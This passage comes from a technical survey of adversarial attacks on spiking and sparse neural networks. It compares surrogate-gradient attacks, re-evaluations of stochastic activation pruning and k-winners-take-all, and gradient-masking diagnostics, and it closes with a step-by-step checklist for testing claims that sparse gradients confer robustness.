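Max pooling cannot be the whole explanation, because after the swap an undefended SEW-ResNet18 still kept 25.72% accuracy under PGD, more than the defended WRN-16. The input encoding may be one reason. Luu and colleagues use phase coding, in which successive spikes carry weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that a pixel's spikes give its value in binary. With eight digits, 127/256 is 01111111 and 128/256 is 10000000, so a rise of less than 0.004 changes every spike. Like thermometer encoding, this makes the network's input a step function of the image, and an attacker needs a good substitute for its derivative as well as for those of the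 neurons.

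## Attacking spiking networks with better substitute gradients

Luu and colleagues changed both the network and the attacker's gradient when they replaced max pooling with average pooling. With a spiking network, it is easy to change only the gradient. The surrogate doesn't affect a trained network's outputs, so an attacker can try several surrogates on the same network, and any difference in success comes from the attack.

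*Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) attacked spiking networks using seven surrogate gradients. Each attack kept the real spikes in the forward pass and changed only the backward pass, which makes it a form of BPDA. The table shows how often Auto-PGD succeeded at a budget of 0.031 on images that the networks had classified correctly. HIRE is an adversarial training method designed for spiking networks. The network in the last column was adversarially trained with extra images from an image generator.

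| Surrogate used in the attack | VGG-16, no defence, CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, HIRE, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, extra images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 95.4% | 55.4% |
| Error function | 90.6% | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 95.9% | 54.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 37.9% | 55.5% |
| Rectangle | 75.1% | 94.9% | 56.0% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 26.2% | 40.4% |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 80.8% | 34.1% |
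| HIRE's own | not applicable | 68.0% | not applicable |

The undefended VGG-16 appears to withstand more than 80% of attacks that use the fast sigmoid, but attacks that use the arctangent show that it has almost no robustness.

The most likely mistake in practice is to attack with the surrogate used in training. On the CIFAR-100 network, HIRE's surrogate failed on 32% of images, while the piecewise linear one failed on only 4%. But on a CIFAR-10 network trained with HIRE, HIRE's surrogate worked best, with a 98.5% success rate. The piecewise exponential did badly on all three networks in the table but was the best on ImageNet. An attacker therefore has to try several surrogates.

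The optimiser also affects how often an attack succeeds. On another adversarially trained network, Xu and colleagues ran 40-step attacks using the arctangent substitute gradient. PGD succeeded on 47.9% of images and Auto-PGD on 73.0%.

### Following firing rates

Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, asked whether an attacker needs to follow individual spikes. They randomly shuffled the order of each neuron's spikes, so that only the number of spikes could carry information. The accuracy of a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.06% to 92.21%, and even on CIFAR10-DVS, a version recorded with an event camera, accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 75.4%. These networks evidently encode information mostly in firing rates.

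Their attack, RGA, treats each neuron as a smooth function from its average input I to its firing rate r. For a neuron with threshold θ that keeps all of its potential between steps, the slope is

dr/dI ≈ 1/(2θ) for I between 0 and 2θ, and 0 elsewhere

The earlier neuron, with a threshold of 1, doubles its spike count when its input rises from 0.49 to 0.5. RGA gives it a slope of 0.5, which misses the jump but correctly indicates that more input produces more spikes. With a constant input, a neuron spikes at every step once I reaches θ, so its slope should be zero beyond θ. Bu and colleagues extended the nonzero range to 2θ because real inputs vary over time, and a cutoff at θ would have wrongly given many neurons a slope of zero.

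With one FGSM step at 8/255, RGA raised the success rate on an undefended ResNet-17 from 84.2% to 92.9%. With five steps of PGD, both RGA and the training surrogate succeeded on more than 99.9% of images, so this test could not show whether RGA would help against a network with some robustness.

### Surrogates that the attacker cannot see

Someone who obtains a network's trained weights may not know which surrogate its developers used. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) call such surrogates invisible and argue that knowing the training surrogate may not help much, since it was meant to improve the weights, not to find harmful changes to an image.

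Their alternative takes its shape from the network itself. They imagine nudging a neuron's potential u by random amounts, with the same spread σ as the potentials in its layer, and work out the average effect on its output. The result is a bell curve:

ds/du ≈ exp( −(u − θ − b)² / 2σ² ) / (σ√(2π))

If the potentials are widely spread, the curve is wide. The shift b, which is half of σ, is included because most neurons are below the threshold most of the time and would otherwise dominate the gradient.

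Lun and colleagues used FGSM at 8/255 to attack a ResNet-18 trained with a rectangular surrogate of width 1. The attack succeeded on 52.4% of images with the same rectangle, 27.2% with one half as wide, 64.1% with one twice as wide, and 79.6% with their new surrogate. So width matters as well as shape, and some of the surrogates that did poorly in Xu and colleagues' comparison might have done better at a different width. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD succeeded on 28.2% of images with the training surrogate, 46.5% with RGA, and 62.2% with the new surrogate.

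### Sharp and flat surrogates

Wang, Zhao and colleagues, whose stronger attack the previous section mentioned, analysed what makes a surrogate good. They considered curves that are symmetric around the threshold, never rise with distance from it, and have an area of 1. A sharp curve, which is tall and narrow, resembles the true derivative but gives almost no gradient for neurons not close to the threshold. A flat curve gives every neuron some gradient, including neurons that no permitted change could flip, so the total gradient is less accurate.

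They measure how far the gradient has vanished for a neuron at distance x from its threshold by

G(x) = ∫ g(t) dt, from −|x| to |x|

where g is the surrogate. G is the share of the curve's area that is closer to the threshold than the neuron is. It is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far away. For the true derivative, all of the area is at the threshold itself, so G is 1 for every neuron that is not exactly there.

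The table shows the arctangent surrogate at two settings of its sharpness, α.

| Distance from threshold | Value, α = 2 | G, α = 2 | Value, α = 20 | G, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.996 | 0.04 | 7.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

With α = 2, the neuron at 0.02 has about three and a half times as much influence on the gradient as the one at 0.5. With α = 20, it has nearly 180 times as much. The sharp curve is more useful if a small change to the image can flip only the nearer neuron. But if the attack needs to push the second neuron over its threshold through many small changes, the sharp curve gives that neuron too little influence on the gradient.

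### Setting the sharpness for each neuron

No single setting suits both neurons, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues choose α separately for each one. They prove that G is concave, meaning that it rises quickly at first and then levels off. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never greater than its value at the average distance. To keep a neuron's average G at or below a level A, it is therefore enough to make G equal to A at the neuron's average distance from the threshold. This gives

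α = ω / (average distance)

where ω depends on A and on the shape of the curve. For the arctangent, ω is (2/π) · tan(πA/2), which is about 3.07 when A is 0.87. A neuron with an average distance of 0.5 then gets α ≈ 6, and one with an average distance of 0.02 gets α ≈ 154.

Distances change as the attack alters the image. The method, called the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient or ASSG, therefore keeps a running average M of the distance for every neuron, time step and image. It also tracks D, the average amount by which the distance departs from M, and sets

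α = ω / (M + 1.5 D)

The D term flattens the curve for neurons whose distance fluctuates.

The theory limits how much of the gradient vanishes, but it doesn't determine which limit gives the best attack. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found the best A by experiment, searching between 0.82 and 0.90. Success rates kept rising slightly as the multiplier increased from 1.5 to 3.5, the largest value they tried, so 1.5 is not the best possible value. They leave the reason for this rise to future work.

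Tuning the sharpness of a single surrogate curve accounted for about two-thirds of ASSG's gain on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The attack succeeded on 75.1% of images with the training surrogate, 84.0% with a tuned arctangent curve shared by all neurons, and 88.4% with ASSG. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues saw when they searched over the widths of a triangular surrogate.

### An adaptive step for each pixel

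Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that even with ASSG, PGD and Auto-PGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps. They designed a new optimiser, Stable Adaptive PGD or SA-PGD, for gradients that are often wrong. At each step it does the following:

1. Scale the current gradient to a standard size and add it to a decaying sum of earlier gradients, m.
2. Do the same with the squared gradient to get v, which records how large each entry has been regardless of its sign.
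3. Move each pixel value by η · m/√v, but never by more than η in either direction.
4. Move any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one.

The maximum step η shrinks during the attack by the same rule as in Auto-PGD. If a pixel's gradient keeps its sign, its contributions to m add up. If the gradient reverses at every step, they mostly cancel while v stays large. With the paper's settings, and before the cap applies, a pixel value whose gradient keeps reversing moves back and forth, only a third as far at each step as one whose gradient keeps its sign. Ordinary PGD would move both by the full step every time.

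Without the cap in the third step, SA-PGD did better than Auto-PGD at first but fell behind in longer attacks. SA-PGD also needs a good gradient. With the training surrogate, it did slightly worse than Auto-PGD on the same CIFAR-10 network (75.1% against 75.4%), but with ASSG it raised success from 84.1% to 88.4%.

### What remained after the stronger attack

The main comparison used a 19-layer spiking ResNet with four time steps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained it in four ways, each with five-step PGD at the full budget of 8/255: standard adversarial training, adversarial training with the layer-by-layer regularisation mentioned earlier, adversarial training with Liu and colleagues' sparsity penalty, and TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The test attacks all ran for 100 steps at the same budget, and the older ones used Auto-PGD.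 HART combines firing rates with spike timing.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | RGA | Lun and colleagues | Training surrogate | HART | ASSG with SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 78.69% | 63.94% | 69.31% | 75.38% | 77.22% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 80.03% | 61.05% | 67.38% | 70.81% | 73.15% | 86.44% |
| CIFAR-10, sparsity penalty | 77.93% | 52.62% | 56.20% | 60.82% | 65.77% | 77.00% |
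| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.06% | 56.97% | 59.15% | 66.27% | 70.63% | 79.56% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 51.90% | 82.50% | 84.21% | 88.22% | 89.88% | 93.19% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 55.38% | 77.28% | 79.68% | 83.33% | 84.77% | 89.64% |
| CIFAR-100, sparsity penalty | 52.11% | 77.80% | 78.88% | 82.84% | 85.09% | 87.68% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.08% | 78.99% | 79.17% | 84.27% | 86.07% | 89.22% |

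The last five columns are success rates, so higher numbers mean a better attack. RGA and Lun and colleagues' surrogate did worse than the training surrogate on every network here, which contradicts the papers that introduced them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest those papers used too few steps and may have favored attacks that merely start faster. The networks and their training surrogates also differed, so the ranking of attacks could change again on other networks.

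If the sparsity penalty worked mainly by masking gradients, networks trained with it should have lost much more robustness than the others when the attack improved. On CIFAR-10, the sparsity-trained network did lose the most in percentage points. The attack's success rate was 16.2 points higher than with the training surrogate, compared with 13.1 to 15.6 points for the other three networks. But more attacks had failed against the sparsity-trained network to begin with. Its share of failed attacks fell from 39.2% to 23.0%, a loss of about two-fifths, while the network with standard adversarial training lost more than half. On CIFAR-100, the sparsity-trained network lost the smallest proportion of the four. There is no sign in these figures that the penalty masks gradients more than the other methods do.

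The penalty still helped. On CIFAR-10, the best attack failed about twice as often with the penalty (23.0%) as with adversarial training alone (11.6%). TRADES, which has no sparsity term, came close at 20.4% and had better clean accuracy. On CIFAR10-DVS, TRADES did better than the penalty, with the best attack succeeding on 36.8% of images compared with 43.6% for the sparsity-trained network.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues do not define the attack's success rate. The sparsity-trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 18% accuracy if the rate counts only images it first classified correctly, or 23% if it counts all images. Both figures are upper bounds on the network's accuracy under a stronger attack, since this one was still improving slightly after 1,000 steps. Even 23% is only half of what Mądry and colleagues' conventional network kept at almost the same perturbation budget.

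Adversarial training may be partly to blame. For spiking networks, it usually uses five to ten steps of PGD with the training surrogate, and these results show how many adversarial examples such an attack misses. Adversarial training with thermometer encoding had the same weakness.

### When the neuron model defeats the attack

The gap between attacks was largest for parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and learn their own thresholds. After adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 network of these neurons seemed about as robust as the others when attacked with the training surrogate, which succeeded on 78.6% of images. HART succeeded on only 43.4%, but ASSG succeeded on 98.6%, so almost all of the apparent robustness came from poor gradients. HART may have done poorly here because its derivation assumes a particular kind of neuron, whereas ASSG needs only the distance from the threshold.

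HART did slightly better than ASSG, however, when the network turned each pixel value into random spikes (Poisson encoding), succeeding on 63.6% of images compared with 62.8%. That network appears more robust than the one with ordinary input, but the attack was also weaker, with 50 steps and gradients averaged over ten random draws. Some of the difference in robustness may therefore be due to randomness masking the gradients.

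The better gradient needs only moderately more time and memory than the training surrogate. A hundred steps on 256 images took 15.4 seconds instead of 11.3 and used about 43% more memory.

### Defences that move neurons away from their thresholds

Two recent defences reduce the surrogate gradient by keeping potentials away from the threshold. In *MPD-SGR*, Jiang and colleagues treat the potentials in each channel of a layer as a normal distribution with mean μ, measured from the threshold, and standard deviation σ. They penalise the share of it within a distance γ of the threshold, which is where their triangular surrogate is non-zero:

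Ω = Φ( (μ + γ)/σ ) − Φ( (μ − γ)/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is 1.

This could make a network more stable, but the penalty can also fall without any gain in stability. Suppose μ is −0.5 and σ is 1, so that Ω is 62%. Doubling every neuron's distance from its threshold, by doubling its input weights and adjusting its bias, lowers Ω to 34%. In a single time step, every neuron still spikes in exactly the same cases, because a change to the image now moves its potential twice as far. But the surrogate gradient changes, since a neuron at a distance of 0.6 had a surrogate derivative of 0.4, and at 1.2 its derivative is zero. Jiang and colleagues report that their training lowered the mean and increased the spread, which is consistent with some rescaling of this kind but does not prove that it happened.

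They tested the defence with FGSM, seven-step PGD, PGD without the random start, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, taking gradients from either the training surrogate or an older rate-based method. With adversarial training, a VGG-11 kept 33.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 28.6% for the sparsity penalty. They also ran transfer attacks and reported that the network passed all five of the 2018 checks. The best evidence for real stability comes from random noise, which needs no gradient. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with about 23 points for a network trained with weight regularisation. However, the main tests did not include Auto-PGD or surrogates of other widths. A wider surrogate would give a gradient for the neurons that the penalty has pushed out of the triangle's range, and ASSG would widen the curve for those neurons automatically.

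The other defence is threshold-guarding optimisation, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues. It penalises any potential closer to the threshold than a set margin and adds random noise to the potentials. They say the penalty makes gradients sparser, and cite sparser heatmaps as evidence that sparse gradients improve robustness.

This defence faced a wider range of attacks, including FGSM with and without a random start, PGD with up to 50 steps, Auto-PGD, and a version of PGD that targets several wrong classes. The last two used gradients averaged over three draws of the noise. On CIFAR-100, with adversarial training, the network with this defence kept 18.9% accuracy after seven steps of Auto-PGD, compared with 14.5% for the network trained with the sparsity penalty. After 40 steps the gap had nearly closed, with accuracies of 7.5% and 7.2%. None of the reported tests varied the surrogate, and three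 draws are few for noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6 when the threshold is 1.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately, on a VGG-11 with regularised adversarial training on CIFAR-100.

| Version | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 67.8% | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Penalty near the threshold | 61.4% | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| Noise | 68.1% | 25.2% | 9.1% |
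| Both | 63.3% | 33.8% | 9.3% |

The penalty, meant to make gradients sparser, raised accuracy under FGSM by 5.3 points but slightly lowered it under 40-step PGD. We would expect this if the penalty mainly made a single gradient step less useful. The gain under PGD came almost entirely from the noise, which may have made the attacker's gradients less accurate.

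## Defences that silence most of a network's neurons

A spiking neuron outputs zero whenever it stays below its threshold. Two defences for conventional networks also set many neurons' outputs to zero, one by choosing neurons at random and the other by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer. Both seemed to make networks more robust until attackers found better gradients.

### Silent neurons and zero gradients

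A neuron's activation is its output. Activations are sparse when most neurons output zero, which is not the same as having a sparse input gradient. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the chain rule connects the two:

∇f = Σ vⱼWⱼ  (summing over the active neurons j)

Here f is the network's output, Wⱼ lists the weights from the pixels to neuron j, and vⱼ is the weight from that neuron to the output. Silent neurons contribute nothing to the sum.

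Silencing most of a network's neurons can make its gradient sparse if each neuron is connected to only a small part of the image. Suppose 950 of 1,000 neurons are silent. If each neuron is connected to a 3×3 patch of a CIFAR-10 image in three colours, the 50 active ones are connected to at most 1,350 of the image's 3,072 values, so at least 56% of the gradient's entries are zero. If each neuron is connected to all 3,072 values, the 50 active ones are enough to make the gradient dense. Silent neurons are less likely to cause a sparse gradient in deep networks, where later neurons respond to large parts of the image. A gradient can also be sparse without any silent neurons, as in a linear classifier with sparse weights.

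Silencing neurons can also make the sum change, which matters more here. This happens if the set of active neurons changes at random or whenever the image changes slightly. The gradient may then be dense and accurate for one set of neurons but useless for the next.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated defence as a game between the network and an attacker. The best strategy in such games is often a random one, so they added randomness to a network that they had already trained. Each time the network runs, each layer does the following:

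1. Give each neuron a probability pⱼ equal to its share of the layer's total absolute activation.
2. Draw r neurons with these probabilities, allowing repeats.
3. Set every neuron that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each surviving activation by its chance of surviving, qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

The division keeps each neuron's average output the same as before. With four neurons and four draws, for example:

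| Activation | Chance per draw | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | not applicable |

Large activations therefore survive more often. (Athalye and colleagues describe the reverse, with larger activations more likely to drop out.) In the main version, r equals the number of neurons in the layer. If all the activations in a large layer were equal, this setting would silence about 37% of them, and uneven activations would raise that share. The network's final answer is an average over several random passes.

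Most of the original tests used FGSM, with the gradient averaged over 100 random passes. The original paper also includes a short iterative attack, although Athalye and colleagues wrote that the defence had been tested against only a single gradient step. The iterative attack moved each pixel value by 1/255 per step and averaged ten gradients each time. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under this attack.

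| Network | Source of the gradients | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Itself | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| With pruning | Itself | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| With pruning | Undefended network | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

At 4/255, adversarial examples made on the undefended network lowered the pruned network's accuracy 26 points more than examples made with its own gradients. This is the second of the five signs from 2018. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the gap and explained that attacks on the pruned network were noisier and took much more computation. That explanation fairly describes gradient masking, but they still presented the higher accuracy figures as evidence of robustness.

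### A correction to the 2018 attack

Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence with EOT, averaging ten gradients at each step of the attack. They also had to fix a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode. This division probably comes from the fourth step above, because a neuron with a tiny activation has a tiny chance of surviving. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031.

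Those figures are for a weakened version of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that Carlini's 2018 re-implementation used a single random pass for each answer instead of averaging several. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, it needed twice as many draws per layer, which silences fewer neurons. If all activations were equal, the share of neurons silenced would fall from 37% to about 14%.

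When they restored the original number of draws and averaged 100 passes, the 2018 attack mostly failed. Even with more than 10,000 steps at ε = 0.031, it made the network predict the attacker's chosen class less than half the time. Adversarial examples built on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which again suggested masking.

Dhillon and Carlini then tried BPDA, keeping the random silencing in the forward pass but computing the gradient as if every neuron were active. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The attack probably worked because pruning preserves each neuron's average output, so the unpruned network behaves much like the pruned one without the noise. The attacker uses one noise-free gradient instead of averaging ten noisy ones.

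The 2018 verdict on the defence was therefore right, although it rested on an inadequate attack. Dhillon and Carlini found the mistake only because both groups had released their code. They also warn that BPDA often makes attacks worse unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, hid the gradient on purpose. They thought accurate networks might always have adversarial examples, and wanted to make those examples "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced each ReLU layer with a rule that keeps the k largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. In their most robust networks, k was 10% of the layer's size, so 90% of the neurons were silent.

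A ReLU's output falls to zero before the neuron switches off, so the network's output changes smoothly at that point. Under k-winners-take-all, a neuron can switch off while its activation is large. As the image changes, the weakest winner i and the strongest loser j may swap places. Both have the same activation a at that moment, but the next layer gives them different weights, so its input jumps by

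(Wⱼ − Wᵢ) · a

where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the weights leading out of the two neurons. A smaller k tends to make the jumps larger, because the weakest winner then has a higher activation.

Xiao and colleagues proved that such swaps are common in a wide layer with random weights. For a given input, with high probability, every other input whose direction differs by more than a small amount has a different set of winners, and that amount can be smaller in a wider layer. An attacker's gradient therefore stops being valid after a very small change to the input.

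They argue that training still works because different training images have almost separate sets of winners in a very wide layer, so a small change in the weights alters few of these sets. They also expected BPDA to fail because they knew of no smooth approximation to the whole network, and approximating each layer would let errors build up from one layer to the next.

The theorem supports the claim that gradients are a poor guide, but it doesn't show that the network's answers are stable. If anything, frequent jumps in the output should make them less stable. Xiao and colleagues' description of the gradient as undefined is true only at the exact points where the set of winning neurons changes. At almost any image, the gradient exists and is correct within a tiny region around the image, so the network would probably pass a norm check.

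### A winner swap with three neurons

Consider a network with one pixel value x and three neurons, of which only the largest stays on. Their activations before the selection are A = 2x − 0.5, B = x and C = 0.2. The output is a score for the correct class:

score = −3A + 2B + C

with the two losing neurons set to zero. The network is correct when the score is positive.

| x | A | B | C | Winner | Score |
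|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.468 | 0.2 | B | 0.936 |
| 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.2 | B | 0.998 |
| 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.2 | A | −1.506 |

Suppose the image has x = 0.499 and the attacker may change x by up to 0.031. Neuron B is the winner, so the score's gradient is 2, and FGSM lowers x to 0.468. The score falls only slightly and the answer stays correct. Raising x by 0.002 would have made A the winner and changed the answer. Both activations are 0.5 at the point where the winner changes, so the score changes abruptly there by (−3 − 2) × 0.5 = −2.5.

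If all three neurons stayed on, the score would be 1.7 − 4x and its gradient would be −4 everywhere, so an attacker following it would correctly raise x. Silencing the losing neurons hides this direction but does not remove the adversarial example.

### Why the transfer tests missed it

Xiao and colleagues checked for masking by attacking their networks with several gradient-based methods and with transfer attacks from a VGG-19 network and from an independently trained copy of the target. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The last column comes from the later attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

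| Network | Clean | Strongest gradient attack | Transfer from VGG-19 | Transfer from a copy | Later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0% | 18.9% | 4.8% | not tested |
| k-winners, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 62.6% | 71.2% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% | not tested |
| k-winners, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 73.4% | 67.2% | 0.16% |

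The gradient attacks were more effective than the transfer attacks against both k-winners networks. Xiao and colleagues concluded that their defence did not show the usual sign of masking, and took the poor transfer of attacks between copies as further evidence of robustness.

But the transfer attacks were too weak to support this. Adversarial examples made on a copy of an ordinary ReLU network left the target network with only 4.8% accuracy. With k-winners networks trained the same way, transferred examples left 71.2%, even though running PGD directly on the target left 13.3%. The two k-winners networks probably had different winners for the same image, and so different adversarial examples. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the original transfer test as weak because it did not adapt to the defence.

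*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* explains that transfer attacks work well when the source model is nearly identical to the target, and that sharing an architecture is not enough. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. The paper also criticises the original evaluation for omitting attacks that query the network directly and for running its gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts.

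### Averaging gradients from nearby points

The re-evaluation began by running PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly without steadily improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. The cause was visible in a plot of the network's output along a random direction. The correct class's lead stayed roughly constant between jumps, and it jumped more than once within a 0.1% change to the input. The attack budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the pixel range, so an attacker could cross many of these plateaus.

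The final attack repeated three operations 100 times:

1. Draw 10,000 random changes δ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ and x − δ for each one.
3. Average the 20,000 gradients and use the result for the next step.

This takes two million gradients per image, but needs no smooth version of the network. In the three-neuron example, slightly under half of the points sampled around 0.499 would lie above 0.5. The gradient of the score is 2 below 0.5 and −6 above it, so the average gradient is about −1.9. The attacker would now correctly raise x.

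Averaging works only if the slopes within the plateaus contain useful information. It would fail on the earlier network that rounds every pixel value, because an average of zeros is still zero. The attacker would then have to compare the loss itself at different points, as SPSA does. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives a similar example of an ordinary network with very finely rounded final class scores. The gradients vanish, but an attack based on differences in the output still succeeds.

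An attack using the averaged gradient reduced the ordinary k-winners network to 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one to 0.16%. An adversarially trained ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy against the strongest of the original attacks. Changing the activation function therefore removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training (eight steps of PGD) was probably too weak.

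### Attacking smooth versions of the same network

A recent defence uses hard selection in the classifier instead of the hidden layers. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaces the final decision rule of an adversarially trained network. The new rule picks the class whose prototype, roughly the average feature vector of that class, is nearest to the image's features. Wang argues that distances to the prototypes change less than ordinary class scores when the features change slightly.

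Each prototype combines a stable average that the network builds up during training with an average from the current batch of images. For the batch average, the original classifier assigns each image to its highest-scoring class, and the network averages the features of the images in each class. This assignment is a winner-take-all choice with one winner, so a tiny change to an image can move it to another class and make two prototypes jump. To compute gradients, the network replaces the hard choice with softmax probabilities, which is a form of BPDA.

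Wang found that an early version using only the batch averages looked robust because of gradient masking. Attacks built on the original classifier exposed it. Wang then added the stable prototypes and tested the new version with three kinds of attack:

- Build adversarial examples on the original classifier, without the new decision rule, and transfer them.
- Build them on a smooth version that uses softmax probabilities in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, and transfer them.
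- Run the gradient-free Square attack on the real network.

The reported robust accuracy is the lowest that any of these attacks produced. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the new rule raised it by 1.6 to 5.6 points across four published networks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. For example, the robust accuracy of the network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* rose from 74.1% to 76.4%. Robust accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.5 to 2.7 points on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255.

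Xiao and colleagues also used transfer attacks, but their source networks had different weights from the target. Wang's two smooth models share most of their weights with the defended network, so they are much closer to the near-identical source that a strong transfer attack requires. Dhillon and Carlini's successful attack on pruning used the same idea, but it came two years after the defence appeared. Wang tried this kind of attack before publication, changed the design when it succeeded, and reported the worst result.

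Removing parts of the method gives some evidence about where the gains come from. These figures are for one ImageNet network.

| Version | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Full method | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Without the stable prototypes | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Without the learned combination of prototypes | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| Without either | 76.5% | 55.1% |

The gain almost disappeared without the stable prototypes. If masking from the hard choice were producing the gain, more of it should have remained in that version. But the last row also counts against Wang's explanation, because measuring distances lowered robust accuracy when the network had neither of the other parts.

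Gains this small could still come from a weaker attack. The tests attacked the original networks with gradients computed directly on them, but attacked the defended ones with transferred examples and Square. The attacks ran for 40 steps instead of the usual 100. The CIFAR tests used only a quarter of the images, so a gain of 0.4 points is about ten images. The prototypes also depend on which other images are in the batch, so the same image might be classified differently in a different batch.

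Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as wrong if any attack fools the network on it. Taking the lowest accuracy from several attacks is also more lenient than this. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another on images 21 to 50. The lowest accuracy is 70%, but an attacker who can choose between the two for each image would leave only 50%.

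## How to check a sparsity claim, step by step

The claim that sparse gradients protect a network means that the network barely responds to changes in most of its input, not just that its gradient has many zeros. Six checks can test this, ordered roughly from least to most computation. A researcher should use the same images for all of them.

| Step | Supports true sparsity | Supports masking | Decides nothing |
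|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the budget and count zeros | Each image has some large entries among many zeros | Many images have no gradient at all | A high average share of zeros |
| 2. Look for numerical faults | The zeros remain with rescaled logits and 64-bit numbers | The zeros disappear, or some values are undefined | A finite, non-zero norm |
| 3. Compare predicted and actual changes in loss | The prediction holds up to ε, and the rise is small | The loss hardly rises along the gradient but rises in other directions | The prediction holds for one tiny step |
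| 4. Attack with denser substitute gradients | Accuracy holds, and the substitutes work on a similar, vulnerable network | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds, but the substitutes may not work anywhere |
| 5. Attack without gradients | Almost no new successes, from an attack that works on a similar, vulnerable network | Successes on images where gradient attacks failed | The attack is weaker overall |
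| 6. Seek a certified bound | A proof that the answer cannot change | Not applicable | No proof found |

### 1. State the budget and what counts as sparse

Athalye and colleagues recommend making claims specific enough to test, such as 90% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 by an attacker with full access. They add that limits on the attacker's computing time are not meaningful, because a network is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

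A sparsity claim should name the loss or class score that the researcher differentiated and, for a spiking network, the surrogate. It should describe the gradient at the input, not at a deeper layer.

Exact zeros and small values should be counted separately, because FGSM and PGD skip only the exact zeros. Setting the threshold for small values at, say, 1% of the largest entry in each image's gradient avoids mistaking uniform shrinking for sparsity. The ℓ1 norm should be reported with these counts because it predicts the damage from an ℓ∞ attack.

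It also helps to find out what causes the exact zeros. The cause can be a ReLU that is switched off, a position that was not the largest in its max-pooling window, a neuron outside the range of a triangular surrogate, or numerical rounding. An image with no gradient at all is a warning sign of masking but not proof, since Lunk and colleagues' theory predicts such images in truly robust networks too.

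### 2. Check norms, underflow and undefined values

Numerical zeros are the easiest to rule out. The researcher recomputes the gradients with 64-bit numbers, then again after dividing the logits by a constant, and checks whether the same entries are still zero. They should count infinite and undefined values before averaging, in case the software silently drops them or replaces them with zeros.

Researchers can also compute the gradient of the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The margin doesn't flatten out as the cross-entropy loss does. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) use it for their attacks in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* because logits respond to the input more linearly than probabilities do. If a network truly ignores most of its input, the margin's gradient should be sparse too.

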